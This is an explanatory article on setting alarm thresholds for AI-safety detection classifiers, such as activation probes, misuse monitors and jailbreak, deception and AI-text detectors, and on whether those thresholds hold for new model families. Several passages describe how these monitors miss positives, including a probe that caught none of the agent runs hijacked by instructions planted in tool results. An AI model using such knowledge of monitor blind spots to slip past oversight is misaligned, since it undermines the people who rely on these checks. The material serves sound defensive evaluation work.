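# Choosing thresholds for detection classifiers and testing whether they carry over to new model families

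## Scores, thresholds and model families

A detection classifier is a program that decides which cases call for an alarm. In AI safety, the cases are mostly inputs or outputs of language models, such as a user's request, a model's answer, or the log of an AI agent at work. Researchers and companies build these detectors to find lies, backdoors (harmful behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), misuse such as help with hacking, and AI-written text. Most detectors give each case a score, which is higher the more suspicious the case looks, and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

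The threshold determines how many attacks the detector misses and how many innocent users it interrupts. Developers have to choose it using data from existing models, but the detector may later have to work on a new model, which the same threshold may not suit.

### From a case to an alarm

One example of a detection classifier is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes inside live systems, researchers have used linear probes to infer whether a model "believes" a statement and to detect backdoored behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

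Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the whole path from input to alarm for a detector of requests for help with cyberattacks. A prompt reaches the model as a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token j the model computes, at one layer near the middle of the network, a list of d numbers, x_j. The probe has its own list of d weights, w, fitted beforehand to examples with known labels. Multiplying each number in x_j by its weight and adding up the products gives one number per token, w·x_j. The linear probe averages these over the prompt and adds a constant b:

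s = (1/n) Σ w·x_j + b

The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then maps the score s to a value between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm if σ(s) is greater than the threshold τ. For example, a prompt with s = 1.2 has σ(s) of about 0.77, which raises an alarm if τ = 0.7 but not if τ = 0.8. The detector only compares this value with τ. Nothing so far guarantees that it is also a probability, meaning that 77% of prompts with this score are harmful.

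Other probes produce a running score. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. Their probe carries a memory from token to token. It would reduce to a linear probe if it had no memory and the activations were fed in unaltered. In the paper's example of 19 consecutive tokens from a harmful request, the score starts near zero and rises, and the alarm comes at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

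A detector like this produces thousands of scores in a long session, so its users have to decide what counts as one case. Alfano and colleagues divide each session into chunks (a request, an action, an explanation) and flag the session if any request or any piece of the model's assistance crosses its threshold. They set the thresholds so that at most 1%, or in a looser setting 5%, of benign validation sessions trigger an alarm, because one false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. The choice of unit matters because false alarms add up across chunks. Their test set has roughly 15 benign chunks per session. If each chunk had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, more than half of all harmless sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

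### Counting alarms and errors

Once the unit is chosen, four counts describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The table gives these counts for a hypothetical detector, first on a benchmark and then on live traffic.

| | Cases | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, positives | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Benchmark, benign | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Live traffic, positives | 100 | 80 | 20 |
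| Live traffic, benign | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of real positives that raise an alarm, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise one, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Both rates are the same on the benchmark and in live traffic, but the base rate, the share of all cases that are positive, falls from one half on the benchmark to one in a thousand in live traffic. As a result, 94% of alarms are correct on the benchmark, while in 100,000 live cases only 80 of 5,075 alarms are correct, or less than 2%.

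People who run detectors tend to fix the FPR rather than the share of alarms that are correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that a threshold set only on benign cases fixes the FPR however common misuse is, whereas the share of correct alarms depends on the base rate of misuse, which is far higher in benchmarks than in deployment. In practice, the number of alarms that human reviewers can handle limits how high the FPR can be. An FPR chosen in advance in this way is called a false-positive budget, and the FPR that the threshold then produces on new data is called the realised FPR.

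Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so the TPR and the FPR each rise or stay the same. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the corner where the detector never raises an alarm to the corner where it always does. A detector that guesses at random follows the diagonal between them, and a good detector's curve bends towards high TPR at low FPR. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called the operating point. For the invented detector, it is a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 5%. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. Some detectors offer few operating points to choose from. Alfano and colleagues also had large language models rate each chunk with a whole number from 0 to 100, and many chunks tied, so lowering the threshold to the next possible value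 could add enough false positives to exceed the budget.

The ROC curve does not show the threshold. Adding 3 to every score a detector gives, for benign and positive cases alike, leaves the curve unchanged, but an alarm set at the old threshold will go off far more often. Two models can therefore have identical ROC curves and still need different thresholds.

### A running example

As a simple example, suppose that scores for benign cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that scores for positive cases follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. Like s above before it is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, these scores can be negative or larger than 1. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates the cases perfectly.

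If the detector raises an alarm above a threshold t, the two rates are areas under the curves to the right of t:

FPR = 1 − Φ(t)  and  TPR = 1 − Φ(t − 2)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies at or below t.

Real scores are seldom this tidy, so the example shows how the quantities relate but does not predict how a given detector will perform. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a pair of equal-width bell curves as a standard for jailbreak detectors and found that several kinds of attack fell well short of it.

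### Model families

The subject model is the model whose outputs or activations a detector examines. Subject models come in families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, as family trees. Each tree starts with a base model and branches into versions that other people have trained further, compressed or fitted with add-ons. The tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Models in the same family had more similar descriptions and metadata than random pairs did, which is at best a hint about whether their activations or their prose are alike.

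A model family here means models that share a developer and a lineage, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Lineage means inheriting weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the same criterion, counting a model as derived from another if it starts from that model's weights, but not if it only copies the architecture or code.

Grouping models by developer usually gives the same families as grouping them by lineage, but not always. DeepSeek built several of its R1 models on the weights of Qwen2.5. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, groups by lineage, placing these R1 models with Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen 3.5 in the other group with Llama. Grouping by lineage seems right for most purposes, because a detector fitted on Qwen2.5 and tested on one of these R1 models is still being tested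 on a close relative, even though the developer is different.

Probes have to be built separately for each model family, to some extent, because their weights w are fitted to the activations of one particular model. A model whose activations are lists of a different length cannot use those weights at all. Even when the lengths match, there is no reason to expect the 500th number in a Llama activation to mean the same thing as the 500th number in a Qwen activation. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe for Beam would transfer to other deployed systems. A detector that works on text can be used on a new model unchanged, whereas with a probe, developers more often reuse the architecture, the labelled examples and the method of setting the threshold, and fit the weights again.

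Fitting from scratch takes labelled examples, and how hard they are to get depends on what the detector targets. They are easier to get for misuse, because the old labels can be reused for a new model. A request for help with stealing passwords, for example, is harmful whichever model receives it. Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million chunks labelled by a language model, and obtained the activations by running recorded sessions, including some produced by other models, through Beam.

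Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the particular model believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to get some result. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be carrying out a trained reflex. A model in a fictional scenario that encourages deceit may only be playing a part. A prompt meant to induce a lie sometimes changes what the model believes, in which case the false answer is honest. Someone has to work through these doubts again for each new model, which may well have been in use for months by the time they finish.

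There is a strong practical reason to build a detector on the model families that have labels and use it on others. To check whether this works, researchers exclude one family from training the detector, choosing its settings and setting its threshold, then test it on that family. For example, in one test, *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) trains a detector of flattering answers on two open-source families and tries it on a third. Researchers hope the detector learns what flattery looks like in general rather than patterns specific to one model.

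### Three kinds of change

A new model family is only one of the changes that can make a threshold unreliable. Reports that a detector "fails to generalise" often combine three changes that cause different problems.

The first is a new subject model. The prompts may be identical, but the detector now scores activations or answers from a different model. In the running example, both bell curves can shift, widen, narrow or overlap more, so the two rates may no longer hold.

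Benign inputs can also change while the model stays the same. For example, a threshold may be chosen on tidy, curated instructions and then applied to prompts from real users, which include typing errors and odd requests. Only the distribution of benign scores shifts, so the FPR changes while the TPR on known attacks does not. Tehabsim and colleagues isolate this effect by holding the detector and its threshold fixed and measuring the realised FPR on a separate set of benign prompts.

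The third change is a new kind of attack on the same model, with the same benign traffic. Only the curve for positives moves, so the TPR changes too. An overall TPR can hide this, because a detector may catch nearly all attacks of one kind and almost none of another. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore report a separate TPR for each of twelve attack families, which are groups of attacks built by the same method and are unrelated to model families.

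Some shifts, such as a move to very long prompts, affect both benign cases and attacks. Kramár and colleagues keep separate test sets of long harmless prompts and long attacks so that they can measure false positives and false negatives separately. In deployment, several shifts also tend to happen at once, since a newly released model may bring new users and new attempts to break it. This is a reason for experiments to vary one thing at a time. If a study changes both the model and the prompts and the FPR triples, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

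### Threshold value and threshold rule

The claim that "the threshold carried over" is ambiguous in another way, because there are two things that one might carry.

One option is to keep the same threshold value, for example by raising an alarm above 0.7 on both the old models and the new one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* applied a cut-off of 0.3 to every model it studied, including a version of Google's Gemma that it left out of the main analysis. A fixed value needs no data from the new model, so it can be used from the first day. But it relies on the new model's scores falling in the same range as the old ones, which is a strong assumption if the scale of the activations differs.

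The other is the threshold rule, the recipe that produced the number. A common rule is to take the benign scores of whichever model the detector is watching and raise an alarm above their 99th percentile. Tehabsim and colleagues write the general form as

τ_α = Q_(1−α)(benign calibration scores)

where α is the false-positive budget and Q_(1−α) is the score that a share 1 − α of the calibration cases do not exceed. The calibration set is the collection of cases used to set the threshold. Suppose that the 99th percentile is 0.70 on the old model and 0.85 on the new one. Carrying over the value means alarms above 0.70, and an FPR higher than 1%. Carrying over the rule means alarms above 0.85, and an FPR close to 1% again, provided that the calibration cases resemble the traffic to come.

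The rule sets the threshold from benign scores alone, so it controls the FPR but not the TPR. If the new model's positives score no higher than its benign cases, the detector will stay within its FPR budget and catch almost no positives. Evidence that a rule keeps its FPR on a new family is therefore fairly weak evidence that the detector works there. A fixed threshold that keeps both rates is much stronger evidence, because nobody adjusted it for the new family.

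Applying a rule to a new model also requires data from that model. Benign examples are usually easier to find than positives, but someone still has to check that they are benign. A simpler version uses unlabelled data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) moved detectors to new areas of work, such as medicine and banking, and reset one threshold on 200 unlabelled agent logs to reproduce an earlier alarm rate. This holds constant the share of all cases that raise an alarm, which differs from the FPR but is close to it when positives are rare. If hijacked agents are much more common in the new batch than in the old one, keeping the alarm rate constant raises the threshold, and the detector misses a larger share of them.

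## Measuring a detector without choosing a threshold

A threshold is only useful if the detector's scores separate positives from benign cases. Researchers usually check this before they choose a threshold, and they most often report the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve.

### AUROC as a ranking probability

The AUROC has a second meaning that is easier to work with than an area. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen benign case, with a tie counting as half. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, write this as a count over pairs. For P positives and N benign cases,

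AUROC = (1/PN) Σ H(positive score − benign score)

where the sum runs over every pair of one positive and one benign case, and H is 1 if the positive scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the positive scores lower.

Suppose that three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The nine pairs give these values of H:

| | Benign 0.7 | Benign 0.3 | Benign 0.1 |
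|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive 0.7 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Positive 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They add up to 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5/9, or about 0.83.

If the threshold is set at the score of a randomly chosen benign case, the chance that a random positive scores above it is the TPR at that threshold. Over many such draws, the FPR is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ranking probability is therefore the average TPR across all FPRs, which is the area under the curve.

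A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. A value far below 0.5 means that the detector usually scores negatives above positives. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), one simple detector of AI-written text had an AUROC of 0.95 on clean text and 0.07 on text contaminated by random replacements.

In the running example, the difference between a random positive score and a random benign score follows a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

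### Shifting and stretching the scores

The calculation uses only the order of the scores. Doubling all six scores above and adding 3 to each changes the positives to 4.8, 4.4 and 3.8 and the benign cases to 4.4, 3.6 and 3.2, but leaves the table of pairs unchanged. A fixed threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm for two of the three positives and one of the three benign cases on the original scores, but for all six cases on the new scores.

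In the running example, the detector still has an AUROC of 0.92 on a model family whose scores are all 3 points higher, but a threshold of 2.33 flags 75% of that family's benign cases instead of 1%.

This insensitivity is also the best argument for the AUROC, because it lets researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. In a threshold failure, positives still score above benign cases, but the old threshold no longer separates them well. In a ranking failure, positives no longer reliably score above benign cases, so no threshold works well. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) uses the AUROC to make this distinction for two detectors of AI-written text, both built on the language model RoBERTa and tested on unfamiliar writing. One still separated human from AI text well, so the paper attributes its failure to the default threshold of 0.5 and recommends setting the threshold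 on validation data. The other had an AUROC of only 0.806, and the paper attributes its high FPR to an inability to separate the classes.

That second diagnosis is probably too simple. An AUROC of 0.806 means the scores overlap considerably, but the threshold could also be badly placed. The first diagnosis is limited too, because a high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists for the new data, but not that anyone could have found it from the old data.

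The threshold hardly matters for some research purposes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) studies how language models represent different types of lie internally. It uses AUROC as its main metric because AUROC measures how separable truthful and deceptive states are. The paper acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false positives and leaves that to future work.

### Performance at low false-positive rates

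Someone who wants to use a detector cares only about how it performs at FPRs they can tolerate. If reviewers can tolerate false alarms on 1% of benign cases, the number of attacks the detector would catch at an FPR of 60% doesn't matter to them. But the AUROC gives both FPRs equal weight. In the running example, about 94% of the area under the curve comes from FPRs above 10%.

The simplest supplement is the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. For the running example, an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, and 1 − Φ(2.33 − 2) gives a TPR of 37%. So a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 misses almost two thirds of positives at this FPR. At an FPR of 5% it catches 64%, and at 0.1% only 14%.

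*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for this metric in a neighbouring field, attacks that try to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. The paper argues that the FPRs implied by earlier results, between 3% and 40%, were too high for those results to mean much in practice. One standard attack detected nothing at an FPR of 0.1%. The paper recommends reporting the TPR at a low FPR and the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the region near zero. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, prioritises the TPR at 1% FPR over the AUROC because a false accusation can seriously harm a human writer.

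However, the figure depends on very few cases. With 1,000 benign cases, an FPR of 1% means ten false alarms, so the ten highest benign scores determine the result. Partial AUROC is somewhat steadier because it averages the TPR over a range of low FPRs. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* divides the area under the ROC curve between FPRs of 0 and 5% by 0.05 to get an average TPR. Its log-rank detector uses how highly a language model ranks each word of a text among the possible next words. This detector scored 0.893 on the full AUROC but 0.612 on the partial measure.

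For the running example, the same calculation gives about 0.48. A random detector would score 0.025 on this measure, rather than the 0.5 it would score on full AUROC. Some researchers rescale partial AUROC so that guessing scores 0.5. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) uses McClish's correction to do this, which would give the running example a score of 0.73. Partial AUROCs from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same range and scaling.

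*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives. One monitor, which combined activations with text features to recognise high-stakes requests, had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold meant for a 5% FPR budget. Part of this shortfall comes from setting the threshold cautiously, since Gao required 95% confidence that the FPR would stay within budget. The realised FPR was 0.7%.

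In a more extreme case, Gao monitored the activations of an AI agent that read tool results containing planted instructions. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, the same as the running example, yet it caught none of 38 positive cases at the threshold for a 5% budget. The comparison with the bell curves is inexact because Gao computed the AUROC over single runs of the agent but counted detections over groups of up to ten attempts at the same task, and because the threshold was again so strict that no benign case exceeded it. Gao also considers 38 positives too few and had planned for at least 40. Tehabsim and colleagues found jailbreak detectors that similarly had a high AUROC but detected almost nothing.

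Choosing a detector by AUROC can favour one that performs worse at the intended FPR budget. Gao trained a refusal-predicting probe to maximise partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its TPR at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81% and its realised FPR fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version aimed at the 5% budget made the TPR much worse.

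Both supplements still measure ranking. The TPR "at 1% FPR" usually comes from a threshold that researchers set using the test set's own benign scores, so it is the TPR that an ideally placed threshold would achieve. Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change it either. A good result does not mean that a threshold chosen in advance would have produced an FPR of 1%.

### Hand's objection to the AUROC

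The statistician David Hand (2009) makes a deeper criticism of the AUROC in *Measuring classifier performance*, though he grants that it is objective in the sense that it needs no choices from the user, so everyone gets the same figure from the same data. He also repeats the familiar warning that when two ROC curves cross, one detector can have the larger area while the other is better at nearly every threshold anyone would use.

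Hand's new argument is that comparing detectors by AUROC means making different assumptions for each about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose that missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. For that ratio, each detector has a best threshold, the one with the lowest total loss from both kinds of error. If nobody knows the ratio, one can give every possible ratio a weight and average the loss at the best thresholds. Hand proves that ranking detectors by AUROC amounts to taking such an average, but with weights that depend on each detector's own distribution of scores. Hand calls this incoherent, because the seriousness of a missed attack depends on the problem and should not vary with the detector. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector.

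Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the objection does not touch the AUROC as a ranking probability, which makes no reference to costs. They also dispute the assumption that users always find the best threshold, since the best threshold on validation data may be a poor one on test data. They suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case and that all cost ratios are equally likely. If the ratios also take account of how common positives are, then

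expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

A higher AUROC now means a lower expected loss, with the same weights for every detector. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad.

The reply seems right about ranking, and the point about imperfect thresholds matters a good deal when a threshold is applied to a new model family. But nobody running a detector picks a threshold at random. Whichever side is right about coherence, the AUROC averages over false-positive rates that most users will never accept, and a user with a fixed false-positive budget would do better to look at the ROC curve near that budget.

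### Precision-recall area and the base rate

Another common supplement starts from precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If a share π of all cases are positive, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the TPR) at every threshold, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Many papers recommend the AUPRC when positives are rare.

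Precision matters to the people who review alarms, but it falls as positives become rarer, so the AUPRC depends on the base rate too. Richardson and colleagues simulated detectors with fixed score distributions on datasets where 50%, 10% or 1% of cases were positive. The AUROC stayed the same, while the AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting a random detector's AUPRC, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each detector's curve.

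A random detector's AUPRC equals the base rate, which is the share of positives in the test set. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* reports the AUPRC because its test set is imbalanced, with three AI texts for every human one. If AI texts count as positives, random guessing would score 0.75. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) prove in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* that no detector can reach a certain region of the precision-recall plot, and that the region's size depends only on the base rate. AUPRCs from benchmarks with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

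McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the rarity of positives is the wrong reason to prefer the AUPRC. They point out that if a positive ranks just below a benign case, swapping the two raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair sits in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more if the pair is near the top. The AUPRC therefore suits a team that can only review the highest-scoring cases, even if positives are common. For a detector with a fixed false-positive budget, the TPR at that budget seems more direct, and anyone who knows the base rate in deployment can calculate the precision from it.

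### Pooling model families

When a detector is tested on several model families, researchers can either compute one AUROC per family and average them, or pool all the cases and compute a single AUROC. The two results can differ greatly.

Take two families of equal size with the same share of positives. Family A is the running example, and family B's scores are all 3 points higher. Pooling creates pairs that mix the families:

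| Positive from | Benign case from | Chance that the positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.92 |
| B | B | 0.92 |
| B | A | more than 0.99 |
| A | B | 0.24 |

The four kinds of pair are equally common, so the pooled AUROC is the average of their values, about 0.77. The average of the two separate AUROCs is 0.92, which does not reflect the offset in the scores.

*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2018) explains the difference for medical tests whose results vary with a patient's age or sex. Each point on a pooled ROC curve uses one threshold for everybody, while each point on the covariate-adjusted curve uses a separate threshold for each group, chosen so that all groups have the same FPR. The pooled AUROC is therefore relevant if a developer wants one threshold for all families, and the per-family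 figures are relevant if each family will get its own. In the example, separate thresholds with an FPR of 1% catch 37% of positives in both families. A single threshold with a pooled FPR of 1% is about 5.05 and catches 48% of positives in family B and 0.1% in family A.

Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is if the families with higher scores also contain more of the positives. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.5 within each family, which is no better than chance, but scores cases from family B 3 points higher than cases from family A. If 90% of the positives come from B and 90% of the benign cases from A, the pooled AUROC is about 0.89, only because the scores differ between families. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) constructs a geographical example in which the AUROC is 0.73 for a whole region but 0.47 and 0.50 for its two halves.

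Prompts can have the same effect as families. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the AUROC of one deception score based on a Qwen model's confidence rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when the researchers added prompts requesting false answers. The researchers warn that the pooled figure partly measures which prompt produced the response.

It therefore makes sense to report each family's AUROC alongside the pooled figure, and to keep the share of positives equal across families. A pooled AUROC well below the separate ones then suggests that the families need different thresholds. But none of these figures gives the FPR that an old threshold would produce on a new family.

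### Eight metrics on fifteen detectors

*Spotlights and Blindspots* (Stowe and Patil, 2026) shows how much the choice of metric can matter when AI-text detectors are evaluated on real data. It evaluates 15 variants of six publicly available detection systems on seven English test sets drawn from four benchmarks, and ranks the variants on each test set by eight metrics. Three of these need no preset threshold: the AUROC and the TPR at FPRs of 1% and 0.01%. The other five are precision, recall, accuracy, average recall (the mean of recall on AI texts and on human texts) and F1, which combines precision and recall.

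They calculated those five metrics twice, once with the default threshold of 0.5 and once with a threshold chosen separately for each detector. They chose each detector's threshold on a sample of the test data to make the rates of false alarms and misses as equal as possible.

The variance of a detector's average rank across the metrics ran from 0.77 for the most stable variant to 15.25, a standard deviation of almost four places, for the least stable. The variant with the best average rank for F1 at the default threshold, a version of DeTeCtive, had an average rank of only 10 for AUROC. Much of the variation came from the threshold. Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models, improved from an average rank of 11 for recall at the default threshold to 1 at the adjusted threshold, while its rank for precision worsened from 2.6 to 11.7.

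By contrast, the AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR gave mostly similar rankings. No variant's average rank differed by more than about 2.4 places between the two, and the same version of Fast-DetectGPT came first on both. So on these data the AUROC was a fairly good guide to which detectors do best at low FPRs, even though it is a poor measure of how many texts they catch there. The results at an FPR of 0.01% deserve less weight, because each balanced test set contains only about 5,000 human texts and a single false positive exceeds that limit.

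Stowe and Patil also varied the share of AI text in one dataset. F1 rose as the share grew, while the AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR stayed roughly level, although the TPR became erratic when few human texts remained. In RAID, one of the four benchmarks, 97.1% of the training texts are AI-written, so a program that labels every text as AI-written would score an F1 of about 0.985 on them.

The choice of test set mattered at least as much as the choice of metric. Every variant had an AUROC of 0.60 or less on at least one of the seven test sets, and all but one reached 0.82 or more on another.

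The detectors were then tested on three new sets of human writing: 1,630 short stories, 5,000 essays by school students and 5,000 collections of posts from X users. Twelve of the 15 variants wrongly flagged at least 15% of the texts in at least one set. RADAR flagged 82% of the stories, 32% of the essays and nearly all of the X texts. One version of Zippy, which relies on how well a text compresses, flagged 80% of the essays but only 4% of the X texts. The other three variants, Binoculars and two versions of BiScope, stayed below 15% on every set, but they caught only 50%, 41% and 26% of AI texts in the main test sets.

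These are error rates at one threshold per detector. Calculating an AUROC requires AI-written text, which the three new sets lack, so the results don't show whether RADAR's scores were only too high on X posts or whether RADAR cannot tell such posts from AI text at all.

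## Choosing a threshold

An ROC curve shows which pairs of TPR and FPR a detector can achieve, but not which pair to use. The best choice depends on how bad a missed attack is compared with a false alarm, and on how common attacks are. Some researchers give the two error rates equal weight, some fix the FPR in advance, and others assign a number to the harm from each kind of error. In the running example, where benign scores have mean 0 and positive scores have mean 2, these rules lead to very different thresholds.

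### Youden's index

Youden's index is the TPR minus the FPR:

J = TPR − FPR

The Youden threshold maximizes J, which is the TPR minus the FPR. William Youden proposed the index in 1950 for rating medical tests, although Charles Sanders Peirce had published the same formula in 1884. J is 0 for a detector that guesses at random and 1 for a detector that makes no errors. On the ROC plot, J is the height of the curve above the diagonal. If the curve is smooth, its slope is 1 where J is largest, so lowering the threshold slightly from there would raise the TPR and the FPR by about the same amount.

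Maximising J also maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of benign cases that the detector classifies correctly:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2 = (J + 1)/2

In the running example, J is largest where the two bell curves cross, at a threshold of 1. The TPR there is 84% and the FPR is 16%, so J is 0.68 and balanced accuracy is 84%. Even at these rates, only about 0.5% of alarms are real if one case in 1,000 is positive. Out of 100,000 cases, the detector catches 84 of the 100 positives and flags about 15,850 benign cases.

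Part of the rule's appeal is that it needs no estimate of costs or of the base rate. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that it makes an assumption about them anyway. Let π be the base rate, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost per case = π·C_miss·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·C_false·FPR

Maximising J is certain to minimise this cost only if π·C_miss = (1 − π)·C_false, because the two error rates then have equal weight. If one case in 1,000 is positive, this condition holds only when a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

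Youden wrote that his index treats misses and false alarms as equally undesirable. Smits points out that this is true only if half of all cases are positive, and compares two populations in which a medical test has the same error rates but 25% of people are ill in one and 75% in the other. The Youden threshold is the same in both, which implies that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm in the first population but only a third as bad in the second, though few doctors would weigh the two errors so differently just because the illness was more common.

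Smits still thinks the index makes sense for some screening tests, where the disease is rare and a positive result only means a visit to a doctor. Similar reasoning applies to a detector whose alarms only trigger a quick automatic check, but not to one whose alarms suspend a user's account.

### A false-positive budget

A developer with a false-positive budget of α sets the threshold so that it flags a fraction α of the benign calibration examples. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, which seeks the highest TPR among classifiers whose FPR is at most α.

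In the running example, a false-positive budget of 1% gives a threshold of 2.33. In 100,000 cases, of which 100 are positive, the detector catches 37 positives and raises 999 false alarms, so about 3.6% of alarms are real. A budget of 0.1% increases this share to about 12%, but the detector catches only 14 positives.

The rule needs no positives, but the calibration cases must really be benign. If 1% of them were unnoticed positives, the threshold in the running example would rise to about 2.46 and the TPR would fall from 37% to 32%.

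*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) compares this rule with one that minimises total errors, using figures that match the running example. The threshold for a 5% budget is 1.65 whatever the share of positives. The threshold that minimises total errors is 1 if both classes are equally common, but falls to 0.65 if positives are twice as common as benign cases, which raises the FPR to 25.7%. A developer who tunes for accuracy on a benchmark that is mostly attacks will get a threshold that is far too low for ordinary traffic.

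### Weighing misses against false alarms

The most direct rule is to estimate the costs and the base rate and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. On a smooth ROC curve that bends steadily, this is the point where the slope equals (1 − π)·C_false / (π·C_miss). For the running example, the slope at threshold t is e^(2t − 2), which gives

t = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π)·C_false / (π·C_miss)]

If one case in 1,000 is positive and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 2.15. It rises to 3.30 if a miss is only 10 times as bad, and to 4.45 if the two errors are equally bad. At 4.45, the detector misses more than 99% of positives. The table compares the rules for 100,000 cases, 100 of them positive.

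| Rule | Threshold | Positives caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden | 1.00 | 84 | 15,850 | 0.5% |
| Cost, miss 100 times as bad | 2.15 | 44 | 1,570 | 2.7% |
| 1% budget | 2.33 | 37 | 999 | 3.6% |
| Cost, miss 10 times as bad | 3.30 | 10 | 48 | 17% |

Suppose that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The errors at the Youden threshold are then as bad as about 17,400 false alarms. Switching the detector off would miss all 100 positives, which is equivalent to only 10,000 false alarms. The total for the 1% budget is about 7,280, close to the minimum of 7,170.

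A false-alarm budget also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the running example, at this base rate, a 1% budget is optimal if a miss is about 70 times as bad. A developer who thinks the ratio is closer to 1,000 should allow more false alarms.

If the detector's output is a reliable probability p that a case is positive, the cost rule simplifies to raising an alarm when p is greater than C_false/(C_false + C_miss). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%. The common default of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. The probabilities also have to match the base rate in deployment. If attacks are rare there, probabilities fitted to a benchmark that is half attacks will be much too high.

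It is hard to determine how bad each kind of error is. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a 2025 article on Youden's index, calls the choice of which error matters more a clinical decision rather than a statistical one. In AI safety, the choice likewise belongs to whoever is responsible for the consequences. Kramár and colleagues, for example, put cost weights on the errors of their Gemini probes. Smits suggests that it is enough to know qualitatively which error is more important to avoid. That seems too optimistic when positives are rare. Someone who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad agree on which error is worse, but their thresholds catch 10% and 44% of positives.

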